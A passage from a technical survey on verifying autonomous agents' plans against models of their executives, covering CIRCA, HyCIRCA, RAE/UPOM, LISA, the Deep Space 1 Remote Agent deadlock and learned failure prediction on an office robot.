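T depends on what else is in the loop. Suppose each pair takes at most half a second while the unit is intact. With six pairs in the loop, the test for a broken unit runs every 3 seconds. If the planner adds six more pairs, to take photographs for example, the test runs every 6 seconds and the plan is no longer safe, even though the reaction that protects the spacecraft hasn't changed. The scheduler might make the plan safe again by putting the test into the loop twice. The loop would then have 13 slots, and the two tests would be at most seven slots, or 3.5 seconds, apart. The worst case would be 4.5 seconds, which is just quick enough.

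No schedule can prevent failure if the backup is cold, because warming it takes at least 45 seconds and the spacecraft can fail before then, even if the executive notices the break instantly. The planner has to warm the backup before it starts the burn, and the synthesis loop can produce this ordering. Suppose the planner first decides to start the engine with the backup cold. That makes a new state reachable, in which the engine is burning, the active unit is broken and the backup is cold. The only useful action there is to start the warm-up, but the checker returns a path on which 5 seconds pass before the backup is ready. The planner has no other action to try in that state, so it backtracks to the decision to start the engine and warms the backup first. The dangerous state is then unreachable, so the plan needs no action for it. The warm-up delays the burn by at most about a minute and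 a half, out of an hour.

### What the experiments measured

CIRCA's planner starts with a single state for everything except failure, and splits states only when it needs more detail. A 1999 example uses the packing arm, a simulated Puma robot that was one of CIRCA's early test cases. The unfinished plan has three states: no emergency, emergency, and failure. Pushing the emergency button would prevent the failure, but the arm can do that only with an empty gripper, and the emergency state doesn't specify what the gripper holds. So the planner splits that state in two. Pushing the button preempts the failure if the gripper is empty, but if it holds a part, the planner has to find another action or make sure the situation never arises. The planner adds the gripper detail only to the emergency state, where it matters.

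The 2004 experiments tested backjumping. Goldman and colleagues ran the same planner twice on each problem. One version always undid its latest decision after a failed check, and the other used the counterexample to choose. They report three problems from their collection of 23 in detail:

| Problem | Undo the latest decision | Use the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Cassini, warming a backup before a critical phase | 143 steps back, 1.5 s | 58 steps back, 0.9 s |
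| Robot arm workstation | 235 steps back, no plan after 20 minutes | 93 steps back, 4.9 s |
| Simpler arm problem with no safe plan | 90 steps back, about 0.5 s | 6 steps back, 0.085 s |

The gain on Cassini is modest, and both versions examined the same 66 states. On the harder arm problem, only the improved version found a plan. The last row also matters because an agent needs to find out quickly when no safe plan exists.

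Goldman and colleagues also designed problems to mislead the planner. In one family, the planner favors a chain of actions that leads to a goal, but a decision at the start of the chain makes safety impossible. As the chain grew to eight steps, planning time grew exponentially without backjumping and linearly with it. This problem suits backjumping perfectly, so the result is little evidence of how much it helps in typical cases. In another family, the planner had to find the right order for a series of actions, and its first guess was always wrong. Backjumping helped less here, because the latest action did cause each failure and the planner still had to work through all the orders.

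CIRCA first checked its plans with Kronos, a general-purpose model checker for timed automata. Kronos required a complete translation of the plan for every check, even though the planner had changed only one decision since the last one. In 2001, Musliner and Goldman wrote a checker, described in *Synthesis-Specific Verification*, that works directly from the planner's descriptions and generates states only when it reaches them. In experiments on a variety of problems, it reduced the total checking time from 31.4 to 13.2 seconds.

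The largest improvement came in 2011, for plans in which the executive reacts quickly and repeatedly during a slow process. For example, a vehicle might keep making small course corrections on a long journey and also need to send a message while its path is clear. Without the improvement, the checker treats each correction as a different situation because it happens at a slightly different time. The new method detects two states that alternate like this and replaces the whole series of situations with three.

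Goldman and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft problem that required 62 checks. The original checker took over 4,000 seconds, and the improved one took 3.6. Most of the difference came from the last six checks. In another spacecraft problem, the old checker took 164 seconds on a single check and returned a counterexample 20,002 states long, nearly all of it the same two states repeated. The new checker's counterexample had six states, and CIRCA solved the entire problem in under a tenth of a second. But the method worked only for loops of two states, and in 2011 its inventors had only an informal proof that it was correct. A method used in a safety checker needs a more rigorous proof, because an error could make the checker miss a path to failure.

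All these comparisons measure how quickly CIRCA finds or checks a plan, not whether an executive then did what the checker predicted. The case that it will do so rests on the executive's design and on Musliner and Goldman's argument that if the model, the planner and the checker are correct, the plan will be correct and the executive will run it correctly. They call such plans "correct by construction". The argument seems sound, but it assumes a lot. If an engineer writes 5 seconds in the model where the spacecraft has only 3, CIRCA will verify a plan that may still lose the spacecraft.

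### Accepting some risk, and sharing reactions between agents

CIRCA's original planner accepted a plan only if it was guaranteed to avoid failure. In the Cassini example, suppose the engineer adds an event that can break the backup too. Once both units are broken, nothing can prevent a failure during the burn, and never starting the burn also leads to failure. The planner would therefore find no plan.

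Even when CIRCA found a safe plan, the plan could be useless. CIRCA's developers once modelled an aircraft whose landing gear could fail, with no way to repair it or to land safely without it. CIRCA quickly produced a safe plan in which the aircraft stayed on the runway.

A later version estimates how likely each path to failure is, and ignores enough of the least likely ones for the planner to deal with the rest. The total probability of the ignored transitions indicates how risky the plan is. In the aircraft example, the planner can leave out the landing-gear failure so that the aircraft can take off. The plan then includes an extra test for that failure, and if it happens, the executive switches to another plan that keeps the aircraft circling the airport while CIRCA works out what to do.

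Another extension divides one reaction between several agents. For example, one aircraft watches for a fire's hot spot and another responds to it. This adds two steps to the worst case, because the first aircraft has to send messages often enough and the second has to check for them often enough. Each must also plan around what the other has promised to do, and report if it cannot write a plan that keeps its own promise. The model therefore has to cover a commitment by another agent's executive as well as the agent's own.

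### HyCIRCA and continuous motion

A timed automaton represents a physical process only by how long it takes. The Cassini model does not include temperature, so its warm-up time for a unit is 45 to 90 seconds however cold the unit is. This is adequate if the time limits are right, but an engineer may find it hard to set limits that are both safe and useful for an aircraft whose speed, height and fuel use affect one another.

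HyCIRCA, which the company SIFT developed with Carnegie Mellon University between 2016 and 2018, adds a more detailed check. The planner still searches through states without clocks, and the timed-automaton checker still tests the timing. A plan that passes then goes to dReach, a tool that checks hybrid automata. Hybrid automata have discrete states, as timed automata do, but each state also has equations for how quantities such as position and speed change. If dReach finds a path to failure, HyCIRCA translates it back into planning decisions and uses it for backjumping, as it does with the timed-automaton checker.

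Exact reasoning about such equations is either extremely slow or impossible in general. dReach relies on a solver called dReal, which avoids this problem by allowing a small error, δ. Where the model requires a quantity to be exactly zero, for example, dReal accepts anything within δ of zero. If dReal finds no path to failure even with this error allowed, there is none within the limits dReach examines, which are a set number of state changes and a set duration. If it does find one, either the system is unsafe or a disturbance of about size δ could make it so. Goldman and colleagues argue that a system so easily made unsafe should fail the check anyway.

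The slack causes more trouble when the question is whether a plan can achieve its goal, since a plan might appear to succeed only because dReal allowed a small error. For mission planning, the developers therefore added a random search for exact values that satisfy all the equations. HyCIRCA accepts a plan only after this search finds such values.

They originally intended to run dReal after every planning decision, like the timed-automaton checker, but had to scale back the design because this took too much computation. In one of their test problems, a driver sets off for the city centre, then makes a phone call and listens to a podcast on the way. When the planner finds that the driver can't reach the centre, it should go straight back to the decision to set off, because the phone call and the podcast made no difference. But those two activities could happen at almost any time during the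 drive, and dReal was often slow in such cases because it had so many equally good timings to consider. Random sampling helped here as well, because the checker needs only one of those timings to produce a counterexample.

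## Simulating the executive, or rewriting the plan to fit it

CIRCA can search every behaviour of a plan because its executive does little more than run a loop. But most robots' executives run procedures that are ordinary programs, with loops, tests and calls to other software, and a model of everything such a program might do is often too big to search. An agent can still try some of the possible runs by projection, which means simulating its executive's procedures from the present situation, following one possible course of events at a time.

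In the 1990s, Drew McDermott and Michael Beetz developed a planner for reactive plans, which were programs in McDermott's Reactive Plan Language that could run several activities in parallel and respond to events. The planner simulated a program against a model of the world, searched the record of the run for faults, such as an unachieved goal, and rewrote the program to remove them. This kind of simulation, called projection, is good at exposing activities that interfere with each other, such as the household robot driving to the charger while its arm is still lowering the cup, but only if the simulation includes the executive's rule for running tasks together.

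*Propice-Plan* (Despouys and Ingrand, 1999) added look-ahead to Propice, an existing executive that is a version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). If a procedure fails, Propice tries every other procedure that applies, with every possible choice of values, and reports failure only when all of them have failed (Lemai and Ingrand, *Interleaving Temporal Planning and Execution*). For example, if it can't take a picture with one camera, it may use a spare. Propice-Plan anticipates the executive's upcoming choices and searches for a branch that may succeed, so in principle it could pick the spare camera before the first one fails.

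The planner could look ahead only under the usual simplifications of planning, including the assumption that every action has a certain outcome. Propice-Plan therefore explored the choices the executive could make, but not the ways its actions could go wrong. Verifying the procedures instead was hardly an option at the time. According to Ingrand, two later attempts to formalize PRS procedures remained theoretical, and nobody used them to verify real procedures.

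### How UPOM searches

Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, drop the assumption that an action's outcome is certain. Their executive is the Refinement Acting Engine (RAE), and its planner, UPOM, simulates the procedures that RAE runs. They wanted a single set of procedures because it is hard to keep a planner's action descriptions consistent with separate execution code.

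RAE has a library of methods, which are programs for carrying out tasks. In a search-and-rescue example, a ground robot has two methods for getting supplies. It can drive back to base and restock, or it can find the nearest robot with medicine and take its supplies. A method may contain primitive actions and further tasks, which have their own methods. If an action fails, the method fails, and RAE looks for another method that applies in the current situation. It can't undo what the failed method did. If no untried method remains, the failure passes up to the task above.

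Whenever RAE has several methods to choose from, it calls UPOM, which searches as follows:

1. Copy the current state and RAE's list of unfinished work, so that the simulation covers the rest of the job as well as the task at hand.
2. Choose a method for the task. If some methods have had no simulated run yet, choose one of those at random. Otherwise, choose the method with the highest score, as explained below.
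3. Step through the method's program, following its loops and tests as RAE would.
4. At each action, draw an outcome at random from a simulator or a table of probabilities. If the action fails, stop and give the run a value of zero.
5. At each subtask, go back to step 2 and choose a method for it.
6. At the end of the work, or at a depth limit, calculate the value of the run and update the average for every method used in it. If the run stopped at the limit, estimate the value of the rest.
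7. After a set number of runs, raise the depth limit and repeat. When the limit reaches its maximum or RAE needs an answer, return the method with the highest average.

The value of a run can measure efficiency or success. Efficiency is one divided by the total cost of the actions, so two actions that cost 2 and 3 give 1/5. Success is 1 if everything works and 0 if anything fails, so the average over a method's runs estimates its probability of success.

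The score in step 2 comes from UCT, a search technique that many game-playing programs use. It is

Q(m) + C × √(ln N / N(m)),

where Q(m) is the method's average so far, N(m) is the number of runs that used it, N is the number of runs for the task, and C is a constant. The second term favours methods with few runs. Suppose that after ten runs, returning to base has an average of 0.6 from eight runs and meeting another robot has 0.5 from two. With C = 1, the scores are about 1.14 and 1.57, so UPOM next simulates the meeting, even though its average is lower.

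Patra and colleagues prove that UPOM's choice approaches the best one as the number of runs goes to infinity. They assume that runs have no depth limit and that only the robot's own actions change the world. With a depth limit, a run may use up its steps on the details of an early subtask before reaching the later ones, and so miss a spill at the end of the plan.

### What the simulated runs leave out

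UPOM uses the executive's own programs, and RAE can change its choice as a result. This is close to a reflexive check, but UPOM compares methods with one another rather than with a requirement, so it will recommend one even if every method spills the tea.

The choice also depends on which measure the designer picks. Suppose that carrying an open cup costs 10 and spills the tea in 1% of runs, while fitting a lid first costs 12 and never spills. If a spill counts as a failure, the open cup has an average efficiency of 0.99/10 = 0.099, against 1/12 = 0.083 for the lid, so UPOM would recommend the open cup. If UPOM maximized the success rate instead, it would recommend the lid, provided its simulated runs included a spill. Efficiency is the wrong measure for a requirement such as "the cup stays full".

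UPOM also doesn't simulate all of RAE. A simulated run stops at the first failure, whereas RAE would go on to try another method. The simulation leaves out events from outside too, and relies on RAE to deal with them when they happen. Whether UPOM can predict the household robot's spin therefore depends on where the designer put it:

- If the spin is a step in a method's program, UPOM simulates it.
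- If it belongs to another method that RAE tries after a failure, UPOM has already ended the run.
- If it is part of the navigation software that carries out the action "drive", UPOM predicts its effects only if someone included them in the simulated version of that action.

UPOM doesn't simulate retries, so it underestimates the chance that RAE will finish a task, since a second method may well succeed. It also underestimates the harm from side effects, because it leaves out what the second method does.

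### Experiments with RAE and UPOM

Patra and colleagues tested the system in five simulated settings, including search and rescue, a warehouse, and a building with doors that close unless a robot holds them open. The search-and-rescue setting has up to 9.6 × 10¹⁶ states and 16 methods, which expand to 8,766 once the robots and places are filled in. They generated 50 problems for each setting and ran each problem 50 times, for a total of 12,500 runs per configuration.

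Five simulated runs per decision were enough to noticeably raise efficiency and sharply reduce RAE's retries. Success improved more gradually, up to 250 runs per decision, and more runs made no significant difference. In a comparison using 1,000 runs per decision, RAE with UPOM was more efficient than RAE alone in all five settings and took less than half the computing time of RAE with the group's previous planner.

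Planning didn't always help. In the warehouse, efficiency fell slightly at 250 runs per decision. The researchers suspected that tasks running at the same time were interfering with each other, and the drop disappeared when they gave RAE one task at a time. RAE has no built-in way to manage such conflicts, so whoever writes the methods has to do it. For the household robot, that person would have to anticipate the charger and the half-lowered arm.

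UPOM's predictions of RAE's efficiency had quite a small error once RAE had carried out one or two actions. This is encouraging, but RAE was also acting in a simulated world, and the planner's state was identical to the executive's. On a real robot, the planner has to work from a simplified state and from guesses about how actions will turn out.

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot*, were the first to put RAE and UPOM on a physical robot. The robot had an arm and a camera, and its job was to collect four objects from two tables and take them to a third. UPOM made 100 simulated runs for each decision, which took about a second. The researchers report six trials:

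| Trial | Objects collected | Acting time |
|---|---|---|
| Box available for carrying objects | 4 of 4 | 500 s |
| No box | 4 of 4 | 549 s |
| Objects spread further apart | 2 of 4 | 359 s |
| Arm failure | 3 of 4 | 396 s |
| Navigation failure | 3 of 4 | 453 s |
| Perception failure | 3 of 4 | 425 s |

UPOM chose to use the box, which earned no reward itself, because the simulated runs with it delivered more objects sooner. When the robot couldn't reach a table, RAE tried three times, sent the robot to another table, and later got it to the first one. These are single trials with no comparison against RAE alone, so they show that the system can work on a real robot but not how much the planning contributed.

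The perception failure is more instructive. UPOM simulates looking at an object by checking whether the whole object would be inside the camera's field of view. On the real robot, a neural network has to recognise it. In this trial the network's confidence in a mustard container fell below the 0.5 threshold, so the container didn't exist for RAE. More simulated runs would not have helped, because none would have contained the mustard. Sharing the procedures removes one source of mismatch between planner and executive, but every primitive action still needs a simulated counterpart, and Lima and colleagues had people supply the costs and probabilities.

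The arm failure shows that an agent might also want to predict how its executive will behave while an operator intervenes. A cable caught on the arm and triggered the emergency stop. While an operator stepped in to free the system, RAE kept retrying its actions until one worked. A designer wants this persistence in an executive that should finish its task, but the operator may not.

### Adding the steps that a plan leaves out

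Simulation helps an agent choose among existing methods. Sometimes none of them will work, because the plan is missing a step that the hardware needs.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a factory robot that needs a camera to grasp a workpiece. The camera takes time to start, and leaving it on when it isn't needed may interfere with a light barrier on the machine. The plan contains only "drive to the machine, grasp the workpiece". An executive that receives one action at a time doesn't receive the grasp until the robot has arrived, so the robot has to wait for the camera. Another robot has to calibrate its arm before using it, and the arm swings about during calibration. If the executive leaves calibration until the robot reaches a table, the arm may hit the table.

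Hofmann describes each such component as a timed automaton and lists the constraints that link it to the plan. An algorithm then adds the missing steps. Suppose the drive takes 10 seconds, the camera takes 5 to start, and the grasp takes 3. The camera's automaton has three states: off, starting and on. Switching it on resets a clock, and the camera moves from starting to on when the clock reads 5. The constraints are that the camera must be on throughout the grasp and must not be on while the robot drives, although it may be starting. The transformation then looks like this:

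| Time | Original plan | Transformed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Start driving | Start driving |
| 5 s | | Switch the camera on |
| 10 s | Arrive and start grasping | Arrive and start grasping; the camera is now on |
| 13 s | Finish grasping | Finish grasping and switch the camera off |

One of Hofmann's two approaches finds such steps by treating the task as a reachability problem. It combines an automaton for the plan with those for the components, and a model checker searches for a path to the end of the plan that breaks no constraint. This path lists the camera steps and when to take them, whereas a path found by CIRCA's checker is a way to fail.

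However, a path covers only one course of events. If the drive can take from 8 to 12 seconds, switching the camera on after 5 seconds will sometimes leave it on while the robot is still moving. To obey the constraints for every possible drive time, the plan has to delay this step until 7 seconds after departure, so that the camera comes on at 12 seconds. A robot that arrives after 8 seconds then waits 4 seconds at the machine.

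Hofmann's other approach handles this kind of uncertainty by building a controller that satisfies the constraints whatever the environment does. It works for any program in Golog, a language for high-level robot control, but it doesn't scale well. The reachability approach makes simplifying assumptions, which let it use existing model checkers and handle larger problems.

The same idea could keep the tea from spilling if the navigation software let the planner turn off the spin. An engineer would model the spin as a component that is either enabled or disabled, and add the constraint that it must be disabled while the robot holds an open cup. The transformation would then insert "disable the spin" before the robot picks up the cup and "enable the spin" after it puts the cup down. The transformation can only use settings that the navigation software already has.

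### An executive as a Markov chain

UPOM estimates a method's probability of success by trying it many times. If an agent's executive is simple enough, the agent can calculate the probability instead. Izzo, Qu and Veres designed the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) to be simple enough for this calculation in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018).

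LISA is a belief-desire-intention agent that works in repeated cycles. In each cycle, it updates its beliefs from its sensors and from reports on its actions, then identifies which beliefs have changed. Each change may trigger plans from a fixed library. LISA selects one applicable plan for each change and carries out the next action of every plan in progress. Jason, the agent language LISA builds on, handles only one change and one action per cycle, so it must also choose which change to handle and which plan to advance. Removing these two choices makes the agent much easier to model, because the model doesn't have to track changes and actions left over from earlier cycles.

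The agent's state at the end of a cycle consists of its beliefs, the latest changes to them, and how far each plan has got. Izzo and colleagues prove that if no two plans have the same trigger, the agent is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. If plans do share triggers, the agent sometimes has a choice, and the model becomes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state also depend on that choice. Both results assume that the probabilities of everything the agent may sense and of every report on its actions are known.

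PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, can then compute values such as the probability that the mission is complete within 100 cycles. Izzo and colleagues did this for an uncrewed boat that searches for mines. The agent had ten plans, and its Markov chain had 157,072 states. On a laptop, PRISM took 38 seconds to build the model and 2 seconds to compute the probability, which was 0.6389. In a second version, where some plans shared triggers, the model had 270,268 states, and the lowest probability over all the agent's possible choices was 0.6357.

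The four decimal places are a little misleading. PRISM's calculation is exact, but its result can't be more accurate than the input probabilities, which the programmer writes into the agent's code. These include a 0.5 chance that the sea gets too rough and a 0.6 chance that the human operators then tell the boat to continue.

Building the model takes most of the time, and LISA can reuse it by starting each new question from the agent's current state. If several plans apply, the agent can ask for the probability of success under each and choose the best. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) gives the example of a boat that has two areas to explore and a limited supply of fuel, and uses twice as much fuel in bad weather. When the weather turns bad, the boat compares how likely it is to finish the mission if it stays and if it moves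 to the other area. The model can be reused because the plans come from a fixed library. A planner that wrote a new plan would need a new model, and building one the size of the mine hunter's could take another 38 seconds.

### Proof, samples and probabilities

Suppose the household robot's route is blocked on one trip in 20. Clearing the stored obstacle maps gets the robot moving again four times out of five, and otherwise it spins and spills the tea. It therefore spills the tea on 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of trips.

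A model checker that finishes its search will find the spill however rare it is, as long as the model includes the spin. A Markov chain with the right figures will give the spill's probability as 1%. Simulation may well miss it. Each run has a 99% chance of ending without a spill, so the chance that the agent sees no spill in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The agent needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill, which takes about 3 seconds at the speed of Lima and colleagues' robot. It needs about 30,000 runs, or 5 minutes, for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips. UPOM would do worse because it divides its runs among several methods. If only 60 of the 100 runs use the method it recommends, the chance of missing the 1% fault in that method rises to about 55%.

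| Result | What the agent may conclude | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| No modelled run fails | The plan can't fail in any way the model allows | The list of possible behaviours |
| No sampled run failed, out of 100 | With 95% confidence, the plan fails in less than 3% of simulated runs | The simulator and its probabilities |
| Failure has probability p | The plan fails that often in the model | The list of possible behaviours and their probabilities |

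The last column is a good reason to prefer an exhaustive check where one is feasible. If the route is actually blocked on one trip in ten, the true chance of a spill is 2%, and both the simulation and the Markov chain will underestimate it. The model checker's answer doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how often the route is blocked.

A model checker that ignores probabilities treats a spill on every second trip and a spill once in a million trips as the same result. An agent that rejects every plan with a possible failure may do nothing, like the CIRCA aircraft that stayed on the runway. For a cup of tea, a 1% risk is probably fine, and a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. If the robot is carrying something that must never spill, a hundred successful simulations are weak evidence, and the agent should use simulation only to reject bad plans quickly before it runs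 a full check on the rest.

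## Which undesirable behaviour the check can predict

A model of the executive can reveal failures caused by how the executive runs a plan, which a model of action effects alone cannot. For example, two household robots might have the same plan for making tea, but one spins when it gets stuck and the other waits. A check that uses only the plan and the action effects must give both robots the same result, so it is wrong about one of them.

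The executive is at least partly the cause of a failure if a different executive, running the same plan in the same surroundings, could avoid it. A locked front door stops every executive, so a model of the world is enough to predict that failure.

With an executive model, the checker can derive the spill from the rule about spinning. Without one, a designer could add "may spill an open cup" to the effects of driving, but only after finding out about the spill, and would have to revise the entry whenever someone changes the recoveries.

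### Five kinds of execution failure

CIRCA's spacecraft was lost because its executive reacted too late, testing for a broken unit every six seconds instead of every three. Recoveries can also make a robot late. Bell tested an office robot that sometimes stopped to turn on the spot and scan its surroundings, which took 18 to 20 seconds each time. The executive started these scans without notifying the planner. If the planner has allowed two minutes for a delivery that normally takes 90 seconds, two scans will make the robot miss the deadline.

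Two tasks may also claim the same resource. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) gives the example of a spacecraft on which one task tries to turn a camera on while another tries to turn it off. Some executives prevent this by requiring a task to lock the camera before switching it on or off, which makes other tasks wait.

Locks can themselves cause a problem called deadlock. Suppose the household robot's delivery task has locked the arm and is waiting for the wheels, while its charging task has locked the wheels and is waiting for the arm, which it has to fold in before driving. Neither task releases its lock, so the robot stands still until its battery runs out. The deadlock might never have happened if one task had started a few seconds earlier. Programmers call it a race when the result depends on the order in which concurrent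 tasks take their steps.

Even a successful fallback can disrupt the rest of a plan if the planner did not predict it. In one of Bell's trials, the planner sent the robot down a middle corridor with a door at each end, and the first door was shut. After two failed attempts, the executive abandoned that route and sent the robot to the same goal by the outer corridors. If someone had been waiting in the middle corridor to hand over a parcel, the robot would have reached the goal without the parcel.

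Retries do harm when they can't fix the problem. Bell also put a barrier across the full width of a corridor. The robot stopped, scanned, tried to drive on and stopped again because scanning hadn't removed the barrier. The executive could have repeated this loop indefinitely, so Bell added a rule that ends an action after several failures in a row.

A model can predict a failure only if it includes the rule or delay that causes it. A model that contains only the polling period will predict the late reaction on the spacecraft, but not the shut door or the barrier.

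### The Remote Agent deadlock

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in October 1998 to test new technologies. One of them was the Remote Agent, which consisted of a planner, an executive that ran many tasks at once, and a component that diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries.

In April and May 1997, two years before the Remote Agent flew, Havelund and colleagues analysed part of its executive with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs. Their model covered the locks that tasks had to enter in a table before they could change anything on board. The executive also kept a database of what was currently true. A background task slept until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If a task had locked the camera as "on" and the database listed it as off, the background task had to interrupt every task that relied on the camera.

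The Lisp program had about 3,000 lines and the model had 500. To keep the search small, the researchers ignored most details that had nothing to do with the locks and limited the number of tasks. They then checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If something that a task has locked stops being true, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the background task interrupts it.

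The attempt revealed five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. All five were in the real code as well as the model. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found them otherwise.

The error that broke the first requirement shows how narrow such gaps can be. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they hadn't protected the release itself. If the executive interrupted a task during the release, the task ended with its lock still in place.

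Another error was in the background task, which checked a counter after each comparison to see whether anything had changed in the meantime, and went back to sleep if nothing had. But a change could arrive between the check and the sleep. The task then slept through the change, and the tasks that depended on the camera were not interrupted. Havelund and colleagues suggested making checking the counter and going to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

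On 17 May 1999, at 11:04 in the morning Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken control of the spacecraft. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by seven o'clock the next morning, when the team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The executive had stopped, although everything else on board was healthy. Two of its concurrent threads, which can be called A and B, were waiting for each other:

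1. A looks at its counter, finds no new signal from B, and decides to sleep until one arrives.
2. Before A falls asleep, B sends its signal. The counter goes up, but there is no sleeping task for the signal to wake.
3. A falls asleep.
4. B waits for A's next signal, which A will send only after it wakes up.

This was the same mistake as in 1997, in another part of the executive. The earlier analysis missed it because the programmers wrote this code after the analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues also had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive, because their aim was to try out model checking.

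The flight team found the cause of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. The team also wrote a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it to the spacecraft because they thought that it needed more testing and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

That weekend, the NASA researchers tried to find the error themselves, knowing only that it was related to an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which didn't know what the first suspected, modelled those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reported the deadlock. The result is slightly less impressive than it sounds because members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the tool confirmed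 a suspicion in code that people had already narrowed down.

Engineers did all of this work. The Remote Agent had no model of its executive's locks or signals and did not check them, so the case is evidence of what executive models can reveal, but not of what an agent's own check has achieved. Putting the 1997 model on board would not have helped, because that model did not contain the faulty code. Even a complete model might have helped the planner little, because if every plan involves the same exchange of signals, there may be no safe plan to switch to.

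### An office robot that predicts its own failures

In Bell's work, the robot itself made the predictions. The small wheeled robot, which had a laser range finder, drove around a busy university office floor taking pictures. Its executive had two kinds of learned model.

One kind of model describes how the robot's sensor readings normally change during a single action, such as driving down a corridor. As the robot drives, the executive calculates how closely the run resembles the model's training runs. Bell trained the corridor model on 60 runs and used 20 more to set the alarm thresholds. In 10 other runs, something blocked the robot, or a group of people surrounded it so that it lost track of its position. Bell compared three ways of scoring a run. Each detected nine of the ten problems, and each missed a different one. In 20 normal runs in another corridor, two of the scores raised no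 false alarms and the third raised three.

This model is a runtime monitor that can give a warning before an action fails completely. The other kind of model can be used to predict failures further ahead. For each action, it stores the probability of success and of each type of failure, along with the recoveries the executive can use. The executive updates the probabilities after every attempt. When the executive receives a plan from the planner, it can take a different route if the planned one seems likely to fail.

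Bell compared the planner's route with the learned one in two situations, with three runs of each:

| Obstacle | Planner's route | Learned route |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes scattered along two corridors | 2 or 3 failures, 160 to 189 s | 0 or 1 failure, 119 to 144 s |
| Two doorways that the robot finds hard to enter | 3 to 5 failures, 105 to 128 s | No failures, 121 to 127 s |

Before a journey, the executive also checks whether the robot has enough power. It simulates its chosen route several hundred times, including expected failures and recoveries, and compares the average power use with the limit. In one trial, the robot had 50 units of power. The executive's first choice, the long way round, would have used 65.5 units, and its second, the other long way round, also exceeded the limit. It approved its third choice, which went through the two awkward doorways and used an average of 46.3 units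 in simulation.

Here the agent uses a model of its own failures and recoveries to change its plans, which is very close to a reflexive check. But the executive compares only a route's average use with the limit, so a route can pass even if many individual runs would exceed it. In another trial, the robot had 90 units for a route that used 84.8 on average. People got in its way twice during the first leg, and each recovery used 5 units. The executive then calculated that the robot could no longer finish by that route and switched to one that needed fewer units.

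To get a larger sample, Bell simulated 1,000 tasks on a bigger floor, with a limit of 250 units. The robot failed to finish within the limit on 94 tasks when it followed the planner's route, on 100 when it used learned routes without the power check, and on 83 with the check. Bell concedes that this isn't much better than the planner. The check flagged 111 tasks as likely to run out of power. For 57 of them, the executive found no route likely to stay within the limit and stopped, though some might have succeeded if it had carried on. It found another route for the other 54, and 28 of those succeeded. The check was therefore better at predicting that the robot would run out of power than at finding a route that prevented it. Prediction was also easier in the simulation than it would be in a real office, because the executive's model already listed every possible outcome and only the probabilities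 could be wrong.

### Looking ahead through a recipe

Bell's robot has to fail a few times before it can predict a failure. Barkan and Kaminka, in *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, predict failures using only the robot's current beliefs. In their example, a Mars rover is due to visit three sites and drill at the last one, but its drill breaks on the way to the first. Most belief-desire-intention robots examine only the current step, so such a rover would not discover the broken drill until it reached the third site.

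Such a robot works from a recipe, a network of behaviours with links that determine which can follow which. Each behaviour has conditions for starting, conditions for ending, and a list of beliefs that it might change, but no definite effects. A large behaviour runs at the same time as the smaller ones that belong to it, and when it ends, the executive stops them all, finished or not. Barkan and Kaminka's algorithm follows these rules forward:

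1. Start from the current behaviour and the robot's current beliefs.
2. Find every behaviour that the executive could select next.
3. For each of them, mark the beliefs that it might change as unknown.
4. For each way in which the behaviour could end, add the beliefs that would then be true, and continue from there.
5. When the search is over, delete every link in the recipe that no successful path used.

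The algorithm treats an unknown belief as passing any test. If driving might change the belief "the battery is charged", that belief is unknown after the first drive, so the algorithm will never predict that a flat battery will prevent drilling. If no behaviour in the recipe can change the belief "the drill is broken", that belief stays as it is, and the algorithm deletes the drilling step at once. It therefore misses some failures but never deletes a branch that could have worked. Barkan and Kaminka also tried making unknown beliefs fail every test, but the algorithm then nearly always predicted that the whole recipe would fail.

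The drill example is not the strongest case for using an executive model, since monitors for ordinary plans, which have definite effects, would also detect the problem immediately. The executive's rules matter more when a recipe has many branches, because they determine which branches the robot could take and which behaviours it might cut short.

The number of branches is also the main difficulty. A simple chain of ten behaviours, each of which can end in three ways, has up to 3⁹ = 19,683 possible courses. In the first experiments, the check had not finished even fairly small recipes after three hours. Barkan and Kaminka then tested several ways of cutting the search, giving each 675 runs of up to an hour on random recipes of 2 to 3,906 behaviours. The most effective single method was to merge paths that reach the same behaviour with the same beliefs. When each behaviour had only one ending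 condition, this method finished every recipe with 40 behaviours, but very few of those with 3,906. Recipes for published robots have from a few dozen to well over a hundred behaviours, so the smaller ones seem manageable.

These experiments measured only running time. Barkan and Kaminka didn't use a robot or test how many real failures the algorithm would predict. A robot that is already on its way may also be unable to wait an hour for the result.

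### Would testing and monitoring find the same faults?

Tests would certainly find many of these bugs. They run the real executive, so they don't depend on a model of it. The Remote Agent's testers found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months, while SPIN exposed five, and a single trial in a corridor revealed the loop at Bell's barrier. The 1997 model also took 12 person-weeks to write, although SPIN then needed no more than 20 seconds for a search.

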